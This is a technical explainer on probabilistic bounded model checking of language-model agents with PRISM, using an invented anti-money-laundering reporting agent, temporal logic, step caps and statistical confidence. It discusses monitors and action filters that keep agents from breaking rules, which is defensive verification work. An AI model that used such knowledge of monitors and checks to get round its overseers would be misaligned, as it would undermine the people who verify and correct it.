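# Probabilistic bounded model checking of language-model agents with PRISM

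## Agents as random processes, and the logic that describes their runs

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system to compute how likely the system is to behave in a given way. Engineers have used it on airbag designs, pacemakers and communication protocols, according to Parker's lecture slides, *Verified Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2025). The bounded version covers only behaviour within a fixed number of steps. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, June 2026) proposes it as a check that a company could run on a language-model agent before deploying the agent.

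A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model (a neural network that produces text piece by piece) choose actions such as querying a database, sending an email or filing a form. The agent can respond to the same request with different actions on different runs, so it is usually impossible to guarantee that it never breaks a rule. It is more useful to measure how likely it is to break one. For example, a bank might want to know that fewer than one case in a hundred closes without a legally required report. Computing this probability requires a precise description of the agent's random behavior and a precise way to write the rule.

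### The agent loop

Most agents work in a loop. The program around the language model assembles a context, which holds the instructions, the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model reads the context and writes the next action, typically a call to a tool. The program executes the call, appends the result to the context and repeats the process until the model signals that the task is finished or the program cuts it off. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most deployed agents, the model generates each action only after receiving the outcome of the previous one. So there is no finished plan to inspect in advance.

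The *state* of the agent at a given moment is everything that affects what happens next, including the full context and the condition of the outside world (such as what the database contains and which emails have been sent). An *action* is what the agent does in a state. A *run*, or trace, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end or cut-off. Tuan and Sanyal write it as ⟨s₀, a₀, …, sₙ⟩, where s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the first action, and sₙ the final state.

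The length of a run depends on what counts as one step. A step can be a token (the word or word fragment the model emits at a time), a tool call, or a whole turn of conversation with a user. Twenty steps may cover an entire bank case if a step is a tool call, but only about one sentence if it is a token. A statement about "runs of at most k steps" therefore has no definite meaning unless the unit is specified.

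### Where the randomness comes from

Part of the randomness comes from the language model. Given a context, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program then draws one token from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one. Tuan and Sanyal generated their test scenarios at temperature 0.3 but ran the language model that graded them at temperature 0 to get deterministic verdicts. One unusual token early on can lead to a different tool call, and everything after that call depends on it. Dantas and colleagues argue that safety properties for agents should be probabilistic because the same prompt can produce different action sequences.

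Even at temperature 0, whole runs can differ because the tools and the environment also vary. A search may return different results than it did yesterday, a server may time out, or a colleague may edit the record between two queries. An operator can often estimate from logs how often such events happen.

Users are harder to describe with fixed probabilities. Ordinary customers may follow a stable pattern, but an attacker tries wordings until one works, and past logs don't give the probability of that. Which kind of mathematical model fits depends on whether behaviour is random with a known frequency or merely unknown.

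### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC, consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, and for every state s a probability T(s, s′) of moving to each state s′ in one step. For a given s these probabilities sum to 1. The probability that the chain follows a particular path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ is the product T(s₀, s₁) · T(s₁, s₂) · … · T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ). Labels on the states mark the facts that matter for safety. Dantas and colleagues give "authenticated" and "budget exceeded" as typical labels.

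The defining assumption of a Markov chain is that the next state depends only on the present state, not on earlier ones. This holds almost by construction for a language-model agent if the state includes the whole context and the relevant parts of the outside world, because anything the model remembers is in its context. But defining states this way produces far too many of them. Dantas and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at around 100,000 tokens, and multiplying out that figure gives 10⁵⁰ possible continuations of just ten tokens. A chain that a computer can handle has to group enormous numbers of contexts into a few states such as "reviewing the case". After this grouping, called abstraction, the Markov assumption no longer holds automatically.

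A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices between actions, without specifying how likely each choice is. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over next states. An action can be a tool call by the agent or the next message from a user.

To calculate probabilities in an MDP, we need a *policy*, a rule that picks each action based on what has happened so far. Parker explains that once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain. An MDP therefore compactly represents a family of Markov chains, one per policy, and it is natural to ask for the highest and lowest probabilities of something going wrong under any policy.

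A model of an agent that talks to strangers can assign probabilities to the agent's replies but not to the user's messages. The maximum probability of failure then covers the most damaging user the model allows, including one who adapts to the agent's earlier answers, because the policy that chooses the user's messages may depend on the history. Such a user may never appear in practice, in which case this probability will be much higher than the failure rate the operator sees. The alternative is to estimate user behaviour from logs and work with a Markov chain, and the result then holds for users who resemble those in the logs. The better choice depends on whether the operator is worried about accidents or attacks.

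### An example: the reporting agent

Tuan and Sanyal illustrate their proposal with a rule from American anti-money-laundering law: whenever the amount of a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent must eventually file a Currency Transaction Report. A very small agent is enough to show how such a rule meets a Markov chain. Suppose the agent handles one large transaction and must file the report before it closes the case. A step is one tool call. The agent starts in the state "review", and from there

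- it files the report with probability 0.90,
- it reviews the case again with probability 0.08,
- it closes the case without a report with probability 0.02.

Filing and closing are final. The probabilities are invented for illustration; nobody measured them on a real agent.

In the input language of PRISM, a widely used program for probabilistic model checking, the agent takes a few lines:

```
dtmc

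module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 = review, 1 = filed, 2 = closed, no report
  [] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [] s>0 -> (s'=s);
endmodule

label "filed" = (s=1);
label "closed" = (s=2);
```

The first word declares the type of model. The variable s holds the state. The PRISM manual calls each line that begins with square brackets a command, and it consists of a condition, an arrow, and the possible new values of s with their probabilities. The second command keeps the agent in the same state once it has filed or closed.

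The example assumes that the agent files with probability 0.90 each time it looks at the case, on the fourth look as on the first. This is a strong assumption, because a real agent on its fourth look has three earlier reviews in its context, and they may well change what it does.

### Rules about runs: temporal logic

Ordinary logic can express that a fact holds now. Rules for agents are mostly about order and time (file before closing, never disclose, authenticate first), and temporal logic adds operators for these. The PRISM manual defines them on a single path through the model:

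- F p, "eventually p", is true of a path if p holds in at least one of its states.
- G p, "always p", is true if p holds in every state.
- p U q, "p until q", is true if q holds in some state and p holds in all the states before it.

For the reporting agent, F "filed" is true of the runs that end with a report, and G !"closed" is true of the runs that never close the case without one (the exclamation mark means "not"). A path satisfies G p ("always p") exactly when it does not satisfy F !p ("eventually not p"). The probability of avoiding a bad state is therefore 1 minus the probability of reaching it.

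The "until" operator, written U, is stricter than the everyday word. For example, the rule that an agent must not open customer data before the customer has authenticated could be written as `!access U authenticated`. A run in which the customer hangs up at once violates this formula, even though nobody opened any data, because U requires that authentication eventually happen. PRISM also has a "weak until" operator, written W, which drops this requirement. Mistakes like using U in place of W are easy to make, and a model checker can't detect them because it checks only the formula it is given.

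The operators can also nest. The full reporting rule is G (large ⇒ F filed), which means that at every point of the run, if the transaction is large, a report is eventually filed. This is a formula of linear temporal logic, or LTL, which its inventors meant for systems that run forever. On an endless run, "eventually" sets no deadline, so however long an agent has postponed the report, it has not yet broken the rule. Dantas and colleagues use a variant of LTL for finite runs, reasoning that an agent's plan is a finite sequence. In that variant, "eventually" means before the run ends.

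A step bound sets an explicit deadline. F<=5 "closed" is true of a run that, within five steps (five tool calls for the reporting agent), closes the case without a report. All the operators above can take such bounds.

So far every formula is true or false of one run. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994, adds an operator P that collects the runs from a given state and compares their total probability with a threshold. The formula

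P<0.01 [ F<=5 "closed" ]

is true in the state "review" if, starting from there, the agent closes the case without a report within five tool calls with probability below 0.01. That is a statement about the agent as a whole. A single bad run does not refute it, and a single good run does not confirm it.

Strict PCTL allows only one temporal operator under each P, so the nested reporting rule is not a strict PCTL formula. This matters little in practice, because PRISM also accepts LTL formulas inside P. The reporting agent doesn't need the nesting anyway, since its transaction is large from the start and the rule reduces to F "filed". With a step bound, whether the agent files within k calls is still a different property from whether it avoids an unreported closure for k calls. A run that spends all k calls in review satisfies the second but not the first.

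### What a model checker takes in and gives back

A probabilistic model checker takes a model and a property as inputs. If the property contains a threshold, as in P<0.01, the output is yes or no. With P=? instead, the output is the probability itself. According to the PRISM manual, the verdict for an MDP must hold for every way of settling the open choices, so the program compares an upper threshold with the maximum probability and a lower threshold with the minimum. Pmax=? and Pmin=? return these probabilities directly. A model checker can also return the policy that attains the extreme value. If the model leaves the user's choices open, this policy in effect describes the most harmful user.

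By default, PRISM searches the model exhaustively and computes the probability numerically, whereas a test suite tries a sample of runs. PRISM also has a simulator that samples runs of models too large to search. On suitable systems, exhaustive analysis can handle large problems. Parker describes a study of how two Bluetooth devices find each other, which covered Markov chains with 17,179,869,184 initial configurations and exposed flaws in a simpler pen-and-paper analysis.

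Storm is an independent program that does the same job as PRISM and can read models written in PRISM's language, so a modeller can run the same file through both and compare the results. This can reveal a bug in one of the programs, but not a mistake in the file.

For agents, the file is the weak point. Bluetooth's designers specified how devices hop between frequencies and how long they wait, so a modeller can read the probabilities off the specification. Language models have no comparable document. Tuan and Sanyal note that earlier model checking of multi-agent systems assumes well-defined transition functions, "that LLM agents lack". Someone has to obtain the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, either from the language model's token probabilities or by observing the agent at work. Parker notes that probabilistic guarantees in general depend on the accuracy of the model. If the probabilities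 are wrong, PRISM will still return a precise answer, but it won't describe the real agent.

### How much of this researchers have tried

Tuan and Sanyal define probabilistic bounded model checking of agents in a few lines, as checking whether runs of at most k steps satisfy a property with probability at least 1 − δ. They name PRISM as a suitable tool and leave the application to deployed agents for future work. They rank the check second on a five-level scale of rigour, above plain simulation and below runtime monitoring, and compare it to statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from sampled runs. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether they mean a computation on a model or a large number of trials. Their experiments instead measure how well automatically generated test scenarios cover 125 regulatory requirements. Tuan founded the company whose platform the paper evaluates,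 which is more of a concern for the experiments than for the definition, since anyone can examine the definition.

The best available overview of related work is the survey by Dantas and colleagues, first dated August 2026 and revised since. They searched six databases in late May 2026 and included 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. Thirteen of these are based on temporal logic, and one is based on probabilistic models. That one is ProbGuard, a monitor that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. They found that none of the included studies applies PRISM-style PCTL model checking to agent plans.

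The gap is probably real but narrower than that finding suggests. In the same survey, Dantas and colleagues credit ProbGuard with using PCTL to bound the probability of visiting unsafe states, which comes close to what they report as missing. They also mention AgentGuard, a system outside their 38 studies that learns an MDP and applies probabilistic model checking to it while the agent is running. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found eleven relevant papers missing from their collection, including AgentGuard. A single reviewer had done the original screening. Researchers have therefore already used probabilistic models to monitor agents during operation, but the check before deployment that Tuan and Sanyal describe remains a proposal. Dantas and colleagues consider it feasible to learn a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs and check PCTL properties against it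 in PRISM, which they call a direct extension of ProbGuard.

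## Bounded model checking and why it suits agents that stop

Tuan and Sanyal build their probabilistic check on bounded model checking, an older method that involves no probabilities. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced it in 1999, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, mainly to find errors in circuit designs. Many model checkers of the time stored the set of reachable states in a data structure called a binary decision diagram (BDD), which often outgrew the computer's memory. Bounded model checking looks only for runs of at most k steps that break the rule being checked, and increases k if it finds none. For most circuits, this works well for finding bugs but poorly for showing that there are none. An agent that always stops after a known number of steps is a better fit, because a search up to that number covers all of its runs.

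### Turning the search into a formula

The method needs two descriptions of the system. I(s) is true if s is a possible starting state, and T(s, s′) is true if the system can move from s to s′ in one step. A Markov chain gives each step a probability, but T only records whether the step is possible, so steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.0001 count the same.

Suppose the rule is "always p". A run that breaks it within k steps is a sequence of states s₀, …, sₖ that satisfies

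I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Everything before the last bracket ensures that the sequence is a possible run. Writing out one copy of T for each step is known as unrolling. The last bracket is the negated rule: p fails in at least one of the states. The model checker encodes each state as a string of bits and hands the formula to a SAT solver, a program that either finds true/false values that satisfy such a formula or proves that none exist. If the solver finds values, they spell out a violating run state by state.

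Consider an invented variant of the reporting agent, in which the authority can reject a draft report. A step is again one tool call, and the possible steps are:

- from "review" to "draft",
- from "draft" to "filed" or "rejected",
- from "rejected" to "draft" or "closed",
- from "filed" and "closed" only back to the same state.

The rule is that the agent never reaches "closed", which again means closing the case without a report. With k = 1 the only run is review, draft, so the formula has no solution. With k = 2 the run ends in "filed" or "rejected", and there is still no solution. With k = 3 the formula becomes

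s₀ = review ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ T(s₂, s₃) ∧ (s₀ = closed ∨ s₁ = closed ∨ s₂ = closed ∨ s₃ = closed)

and it has exactly one solution: review, draft, rejected, closed. Five states fit into three bits, so the solver works with twelve variables here. In 1999 solvers could handle thousands. Because the search raised k one step at a time, the violating run is also as short as possible, which makes the mistake easy to see (the program lets the agent close a case after a rejection).

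An endless run violates a rule of the form "eventually p" if it never reaches p. A finite stretch without p is enough to show a violation only if it returns to an earlier state, because the run can then repeat the same loop forever. Biere and colleagues give the example of a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts but, because of a design error, takes in a 1 at each shift instead of a 0. The solver finds the state in which all three bits are 1. Every shift leaves that state unchanged, so the register never empties. In the filing example, the loop between "draft" and "rejected" violates "eventually filed" in the same way.

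### When an unsuccessful search is a proof

If the solver finds no violation up to step k, the rule may still fail at step k + 1. In the filing example, a search that stopped at k = 2 would have missed the violation at step 3.

Biere and colleagues ran into this limit in their experiments. They checked whether a circuit that gives users exclusive access to a shared resource eventually grants each request. For eight users, a BDD-based model checker took 19,595 seconds, while a SAT solver took 16 seconds with k = 10. But the SAT result only ruled out counterexamples of length 10, and they could not fully verify the property because they had no upper limit on how long a counterexample could be.

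Every finite system has a k large enough that checking runs of up to k steps covers runs of any length. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, call it the completeness threshold. For "always p", it is the number of steps in the shortest route to the farthest reachable state. In the filing example the threshold is 3. If a programmer forbids closing after a rejection, "closed" becomes unreachable and the threshold drops to 2. A search with k = 2 then proves the rule for runs of any length, even though the agent can still go back and forth between "draft" and "rejected" forever.

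This threshold is hard to compute for realistic systems. The length of the longest run that never repeats a state is easier to compute and is always a safe value for k, but it can be far too large. For example, if every state leads directly to every other, any state can be reached in one step, but the longest run without repetition visits them all.

Neither number helps with a language-model agent whose state includes its whole context. The context normally grows with every step, so the run doesn't return to an earlier state, and new states keep appearing for as long as it continues. The limit has to come from the end of the run. If every run ends within k steps, the runs of at most k steps are all the runs there are, and a search that finds no violation among them proves the rule for the model. (The classical definitions require every state to have a successor. A modeller can satisfy them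 by letting a finished agent stay in its final state, as the second command of the PRISM example does.)

Software verification uses the same argument. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* warns that too few copies can hide deeper bugs. It also describes an optional check, the "unwinding assertion", which fails if the loop could continue after the last copy. If the assertion holds, there were enough copies.

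An agent is also a program with a loop, and a step cap makes this assertion easy to establish. The manual gives the example of a loop that runs at most 100 times but may stop earlier, and CBMC works out the limit by itself. According to the manual, the correct limit is 101 because the program tests the loop's condition 101 times. It is easy to make the same off-by-one error with agents. An agent capped at 20 tool calls may still write a closing message to the customer after the twentieth, and if that message can break a rule, k must be large enough to include it.

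### What makes an agent stop

Tuan and Sanyal's example of a finite-horizon agent is one that performs "single-turn analysis", such as reading one case and returning one assessment. If each turn counts as one step, k is 1. If the agent can call tools within the turn, the turn may have no fixed length, and something else has to limit it.

A step cap is the usual way to make an agent stop. The program around the model counts the steps and exits the loop at a set limit. Some research on agents includes the cap in the definition of a run. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, treats a run as ending when the agent gives a final response or reaches the step limit.

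A token budget also works. If the program stops the model after N tokens, there can be at most N tool calls, because each call uses at least one token. The true maximum is much lower, since a call usually takes dozens of tokens. A time limit is less reliable. Tuan and Sanyal propose stopping each simulated scenario after 60 seconds by default, but how many steps fit into that time depends on the speed of the model and the tools. A value of k derived from a time limit may be too small after the operator moves to faster hardware.

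The program must enforce the limit, because the language model may fail to follow a prompt instruction to "use at most ten tool calls". The limit in the PRISM model must also match the one in deployment. If an operator verifies an agent with a cap of 20 calls and later raises the cap to 50, the result doesn't cover calls 21 to 50. It also doesn't cover what happens after a user resumes a stopped task, because the second session starts in whatever state the first one left.

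### How the choice of step changes k

*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents work through long sessions with a user. One of its longest runs contained 27 user messages but took the agent over 1,000 steps. To cover that run, k would have to be at least 27 if it counts turns and over 1,000 if it counts agent steps. It would be larger still if it counted tokens. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a coding agent that worked for about 25 hours and used about 13 million tokens. That was a single self-reported run, not a typical one, but an operator who wants to allow such runs needs a horizon that covers them.

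If the program stops the agent after 1,000 steps, a search to that depth covers every run, so the completeness argument still holds. But the search may be too large to carry out. Even with only two possible actions at each step, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, different runs of that length. SAT solvers avoid listing runs one by one, but in 2003 Biere and colleagues reported that their method typically beat BDDs only up to 60 to 80 steps. Solvers have improved since then, but a formula with 1,000 copies of a language model's transition relation is still infeasible. The modeller therefore needs an abstraction with few states, for which PRISM's numerical method can handle thousands of steps.

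Another option is to choose a coarser step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A model that counts only external changes would need k = 2 for this run. But each step would have to summarise dozens of actions in one probability, and the model would omit anything that happens within a step. For example, if an agent opens a customer's record and closes it again within one turn, a model with turns as steps never contains a state in which the record is open, so a rule against opening it would appear to hold. Steps therefore have to be fine enough that every state the rule mentions is visible at the end of some step.

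Choosing k from the expected length of a task is also risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A horizon of twenty would then leave out the runs in which something went wrong, so taking k from the cap is safer.

### When the run ends with a duty outstanding

A cap can stop an agent before it has finished its task. Suppose the program stops the original reporting agent after five tool calls, while the agent is still reviewing the case. The run ends without the agent filing, though it could have filed on a sixth call if the run had no cap.

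*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) keeps the operators of LTL but evaluates them only up to the last instant of the run. F p then requires p to hold at or before the last instant, G p requires p to hold up to and including the last instant, and p U q requires q to occur by the last instant.

Under this definition, the agent that is still reviewing when the program stops it has violated both F "filed" and the full rule G (large ⇒ F filed), since the transaction was large and no report followed. An operator who passes unfinished cases to a human may not see this as a failure. G !"closed" suits that operator better, and the unfinished run satisfies it. The choice of rule also changes the probability that the agent complies, as the next section shows.

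In the 1999 version of bounded model checking, Biere and colleagues count every "always p" formula as false on a stretch of k steps that contains no loop, because p might fail at step k + 1. De Giacomo and Vardi treat the run as ending at step k, so "always p" is true if p held throughout. The 1999 rule is appropriate when only the search stops at step k, and De Giacomo and Vardi's rule is appropriate when the agent stops there.

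Some formulas mean something quite different on finite runs. On an endless run, G F p means that p keeps recurring. On a finite run, it is true exactly when p holds at the last instant, because from there "eventually" can only refer to that instant. If someone wants an agent to keep saving its work and copies G F "saved" from a textbook on systems that never stop, they will only be checking that the work is saved at the end. The reporting rule doesn't have this problem. De Giacomo and Vardi note that its form, "always, if ψ, then eventually φ", still has an interesting meaning on finite runs.

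A tool that expects endless runs can check a finite run if the modeller pads it. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) studied padding with an "end" event that repeats forever while every other fact is false. They found that the reporting pattern gives the same verdict with and without the padding, as do all but one of the standard patterns in Declare, a language for describing business processes. But a plain "always p" can fail because p becomes false when the padding starts, so the modeller has to write "always (p or end)" instead.

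### Why "all runs" is too strict

In its classical form, the check that Tuan and Sanyal describe succeeds if every run of at most k steps satisfies the rule. They replace "every" with a probability because language-model agents are stochastic, and do not elaborate. The reason becomes clear from how a language model selects a token. The network gives each token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

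pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / t)

Here t is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential function is positive everywhere, so every token has a positive probability, however low its score. At temperature 1, a token that scores 30 points below the best one is about 10¹³ times less likely, but it is still possible. The probability of a sequence of tokens is a product of such numbers and is therefore positive as well. One of these sequences is the tool call that closes the case without a report. If the program executes that call whenever the model writes it, a violating run exists, and the classical check fails. (Computers round the very smallest probabilities to zero. With 32-bit numbers at temperature 1 this happens at a gap of about 104 points.)

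Operators can remove some runs by truncating the distribution. The program keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold α, and sets the probability of all others to zero. At temperature 0 it keeps only the top token. Truncation makes a violating call impossible in any context where it removes one of the call's tokens. In other contexts it may keep all of them, for example after the agent has read a forged note saying that the report is already on file.

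Requiring a property to hold on all runs is unrealistic even at temperature 0. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), the language model gpt-oss-120b had to compute an MD5 checksum through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. At temperature 0, it produced the correct checksum in a majority of completed runs, but not in all of them. Differences between the inputs may explain the failures, so they are not evidence that identical runs diverge. They do show how hard the requirement is to meet over many calls. If each call were correct with probability 99.65%, independently of the others, all 196 would be correct only about half the time.

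An action filter is more effective than truncation. The program can inspect each tool call before executing it, and refuse to close a large case that has no report. The rule "never close without a report" then holds on all runs, whatever the model's probabilities are. The classical check suits such a filter because the filter is ordinary code. But a filter can only block actions. It can't make the agent file the report, and the agent might use up its permitted calls on reviews and refused attempts to close. Unless the program files the report itself, whether it is filed within five calls still depends on the model's probabilities. So does compliance with rules whose violations a filter can't reliably detect, such as a ban on misleading the customer.

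For these rules, the probability of the violating runs matters, but the classical check doesn't measure it. It gives the same result for an agent that breaks the rule once in fifty cases as for one that breaks it once in ten trillion. The probabilistic version passes an agent if the total probability of its violating runs is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the agent that breaks the rule once in ten trillion cases passes. Without a filter, the reporting agent fails the rule against closing without a report, because its first tool call alone has a 0.02 probability of breaking it.

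## What a guarantee of 1 − δ over bounded runs says

Tuan and Sanyal define their check for an agent A, a rule φ, a horizon k and a violation allowance δ. The agent passes if

P[τ ⊨ φ | τ ∈ Traces_k(A)] ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is a run, τ ⊨ φ means that the run satisfies the rule, the vertical bar means "given that", and Traces_k(A) is the set of the agent's runs of at most k steps. With δ = 0.01, a run must satisfy the rule with probability at least 0.99. The paper describes this as a guarantee that the rule holds "with confidence 1−δ across all traces of bounded length k".

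That description doesn't match the formula. "Across all traces" suggests that no run breaks the rule, and "confidence" usually refers to how far one can trust a statistical test. The formula also doesn't specify how to treat a run that is still going after k steps.

### All runs, most runs, and confidence

The description mixes three claims:

- Every run of at most k steps satisfies the rule.
- A run satisfies the rule with probability at least 1 − δ.
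- A sample of test runs supports a claim about the agent, with a small chance that the sample is misleading.

The formula expresses only the claim about probability. Tuan and Sanyal probably intend this claim, since they write that their extension draws on earlier work that bounds the probability of unsafe behaviour instead of proving it impossible. Dantas and colleagues suggest the same kind of requirement, that the probability of an agent accessing data without prior authentication be below 0.01.

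The claims differ for the reporting agent. It can close a case on its first tool call without filing a report, so it doesn't comply on all runs. The probability that it avoids this on the first call is 0.98. Confidence is not relevant here because the probabilities in the example are given, not estimated.

"Most runs" here means runs that together have most of the probability, not most of the possible runs. Within three tool calls, the reporting agent has seven possible runs: it can file on the first, second or third call, close without a report on any of the three, or still be reviewing at the end. The three runs that close without a report break the rule against doing so, but their total probability is only about 0.022.

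Claims of this kind predate language models. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) considers a customer who asks a supplier for a component that satisfies its contract on, for example, 90% of runs. The contract states how often certain inputs occur, and the supplier must meet the 90% target however the remaining open choices turn out.

### The violation allowance δ and the confidence error β

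One number is enough if someone computes the probability from a model whose transition probabilities are known. If the evidence consists of test runs, the claim needs a second number:

*With confidence at least 1 − β, a run of at most k steps satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − δ.*

The probability 1 − δ is about future runs of the agent, while the confidence 1 − β means that if someone repeated the whole test many times with fresh runs, at most a fraction β of the repetitions would produce a false claim.

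In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) distinguish the probability of failure from the confidence in its estimate. They study the probability p that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. From sampled answers, they compute an interval that contains p with 99% confidence. In one example at temperature 0.7, they found no harmful answers, so the interval started at zero and gave no positive lower bound on p. They therefore also search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total is a lower bound on p with no confidence error. If this bound exceeds δ, the model certainly fails. A bound below δ doesn't show that the model passes, because the harmful answers that the search missed may raise p above δ.

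More testing reduces uncertainty about an agent but doesn't improve the agent. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs, a large test will show this with high confidence, but the agent will keep breaking the rule. Even if an agent is excellent, passing ten test runs is little evidence of it, because an agent that breaks the rule in 10% of runs would also pass all ten about 35% of the time.

β limits the probability that the test passes a bad agent, meaning one that breaks the rule more often than δ allows. The probability that a certified agent is bad also depends on how many of the tested agents are bad. Suppose an auditor tests 100 agents with β = 0.05, and 80 of them are bad. The test may wrongly pass 4 of those 80 on average. If it also passes 10 of the 20 good agents, then 4 of the 14 certified agents, or 29%, are bad.

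Testing many claims increases the chance of a mistake. If an agent in fact fails on 20 rules and an auditor tests each one independently with β = 0.05, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one rule can reach 64%. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies the risk of harmful output from language models with guardrails, handles a similar problem by dividing the permitted error among the configurations it tests. Dividing 0.05 equally among 20 rules would give β = 0.0025 for each.

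The same letter can mean different things in different papers, so results are easy to misread. In *C-SafeGen*, δ is the confidence error, meaning that the true risk stays below a computed bound with probability at least 1 − δ. *ProbGuard* (2025), the monitor that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, uses δ in the same way and ε for the error in the estimated probability. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, discusses (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, which requires an agent to comply at a rate above p over k consecutive observations while a measure of drift in its behaviour stays below δ. This k is unrelated to the length of a run.

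| Work | Limit on how often the agent may fail | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|
| Tuan and Sanyal | δ | no symbol |
| *C-SafeGen* | α | δ |
| *ProbGuard* | no symbol | δ |
| *AgentAssay* | 1 − p | α |
| Nazeri and colleagues | no limit; p is the probability of harm itself | α |

A certificate with "δ = 0.01" could mean that the agent breaks the rule in at most 1% of runs, or that the test is misleading at most 1% of the time. An agent with a 20% violation rate could correctly receive the second kind of certificate, as long as it also gave a risk bound of at least 20%.

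### What counts as compliance after k steps

The reporting agent has no step cap, so it may still be reviewing the case after k tool calls. The formula leaves open whether this is a run of length k or part of a longer run that doesn't belong in the set. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure compliance:

- "No violation so far" is the probability that the agent hasn't closed the case without a report within k calls.
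- "Filed by step k" is the probability that it has filed the report within k calls.
- "Filed, given finished" is the probability that it has filed, counting only runs that end in a report or a closure within k calls.

In PCTL, with δ = 0.025, the first two are P>=0.975 [ G<=k !"closed" ] and P>=0.975 [ F<=k "filed" ]. "Filed, given finished" is a quotient: the probability of having filed by step k, divided by the probability of having filed or closed by step k. The example's invented probabilities give these values:

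| k (tool calls) | No violation so far | Filed by step k | Filed, given finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.9783 |
| 2 | 0.9784 | 0.972 | 0.9783 |
| 3 | 0.9783 | 0.97776 | 0.9783 |

For k = 2, for example, the agent files on the first call with probability 0.90, or reviews and then files with probability 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.072, so it files within two calls with probability 0.972. It finishes within two calls with probability 1 − 0.08² = 0.9936, and 0.972 / 0.9936 ≈ 0.9783. This ratio is the same for every k because on each call the agent is 45 times as likely to file as to close without a report.

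With δ = 0.025, the agent needs a probability of at least 0.975 to pass. It passes at k = 1 on "no violation so far" and on "filed, given finished", but it doesn't pass on "filed by step k" until k = 3. So whether the agent passes at k = 1 depends on what the operator counts as compliance.

As the horizon k grows, the probability of "no violation so far" can only fall, because the agent has more chances to break the rule, while the probability of "filed by step k" can only rise. If δ were 0.02, the agent would pass on "no violation so far" at k = 1 and fail from k = 2. An operator could therefore help an agent pass the check on a prohibition by choosing a short horizon, or on a duty to act by choosing a long one.

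The criterion "no violation so far" suits prohibitions. In one of Tuan and Sanyal's examples, an agent must never tell the subject of a suspicious-activity report that the report exists. An unfinished run meets the criterion if the agent has told nobody. The bound k should cover everything the agent may do before the program stops it.

"Filed by step k" suits duties to act, such as filing the currency transaction report, with k as the deadline.

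"Filed, given finished" is useful if the agent passes unfinished cases to a human and the operator wants to know how good its completed work is, but it can be very misleading on its own. For example, an agent might file with probability 0.009 on each call, close without a report with probability 0.0002, and otherwise keep reviewing. Its value is 0.9783 at every k, the same as the original agent's, but it files within five calls in only about 4% of cases. The operator therefore also needs the probability that the agent finishes within k calls.

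Leaving out long runs can also make an agent look safer than it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures make runs longer, so runs that end early have often gone well. Suppose 80% of an agent's runs end within 20 calls and comply 99% of the time, while the other 20% take longer and comply only 70% of the time. An operator who counts only the short runs gets a compliance rate of 99%, but the rate over all runs is 93.2%. If the program stops the agent after k steps and the operator counts the stopped runs too, every run has at most k steps and none is left out.

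### Which cases the probability covers

The reporting agent always starts with a large transaction. A real agent would mostly see small ones, for which the full reporting rule, "if the transaction is large, eventually file a report", holds automatically. If only 2% of cases involve a large transaction, an agent that never files anything satisfies the rule on 98% of its runs and passes with δ = 0.025. The operator can avoid this by calculating the probability only over cases where the duty applies.

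An average can also hide a group of difficult cases. Suppose 95% of cases are routine, and the agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of them. In the other 5%, the customer tries to avoid the report, and the agent breaks the rule 15% of the time. The overall violation probability is about 0.0085, so the agent passes with δ = 0.01. If other customers learn that this can work and the share of difficult cases doubles, the violation probability rises to about 0.016 and the same agent fails.

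An average guarantee depends on how often each type of case occurs, so *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* includes the distribution of inputs in its contracts. Nazeri and colleagues instead fix the prompt, so their p reflects only the randomness of the language model. They point out that some earlier studies sampled prompts from a dataset and so measured mainly the differences between prompts. For an agent, a guarantee for each type of case is more informative than a single average, and an operator can recompute the average from these guarantees when the mix of cases changes.

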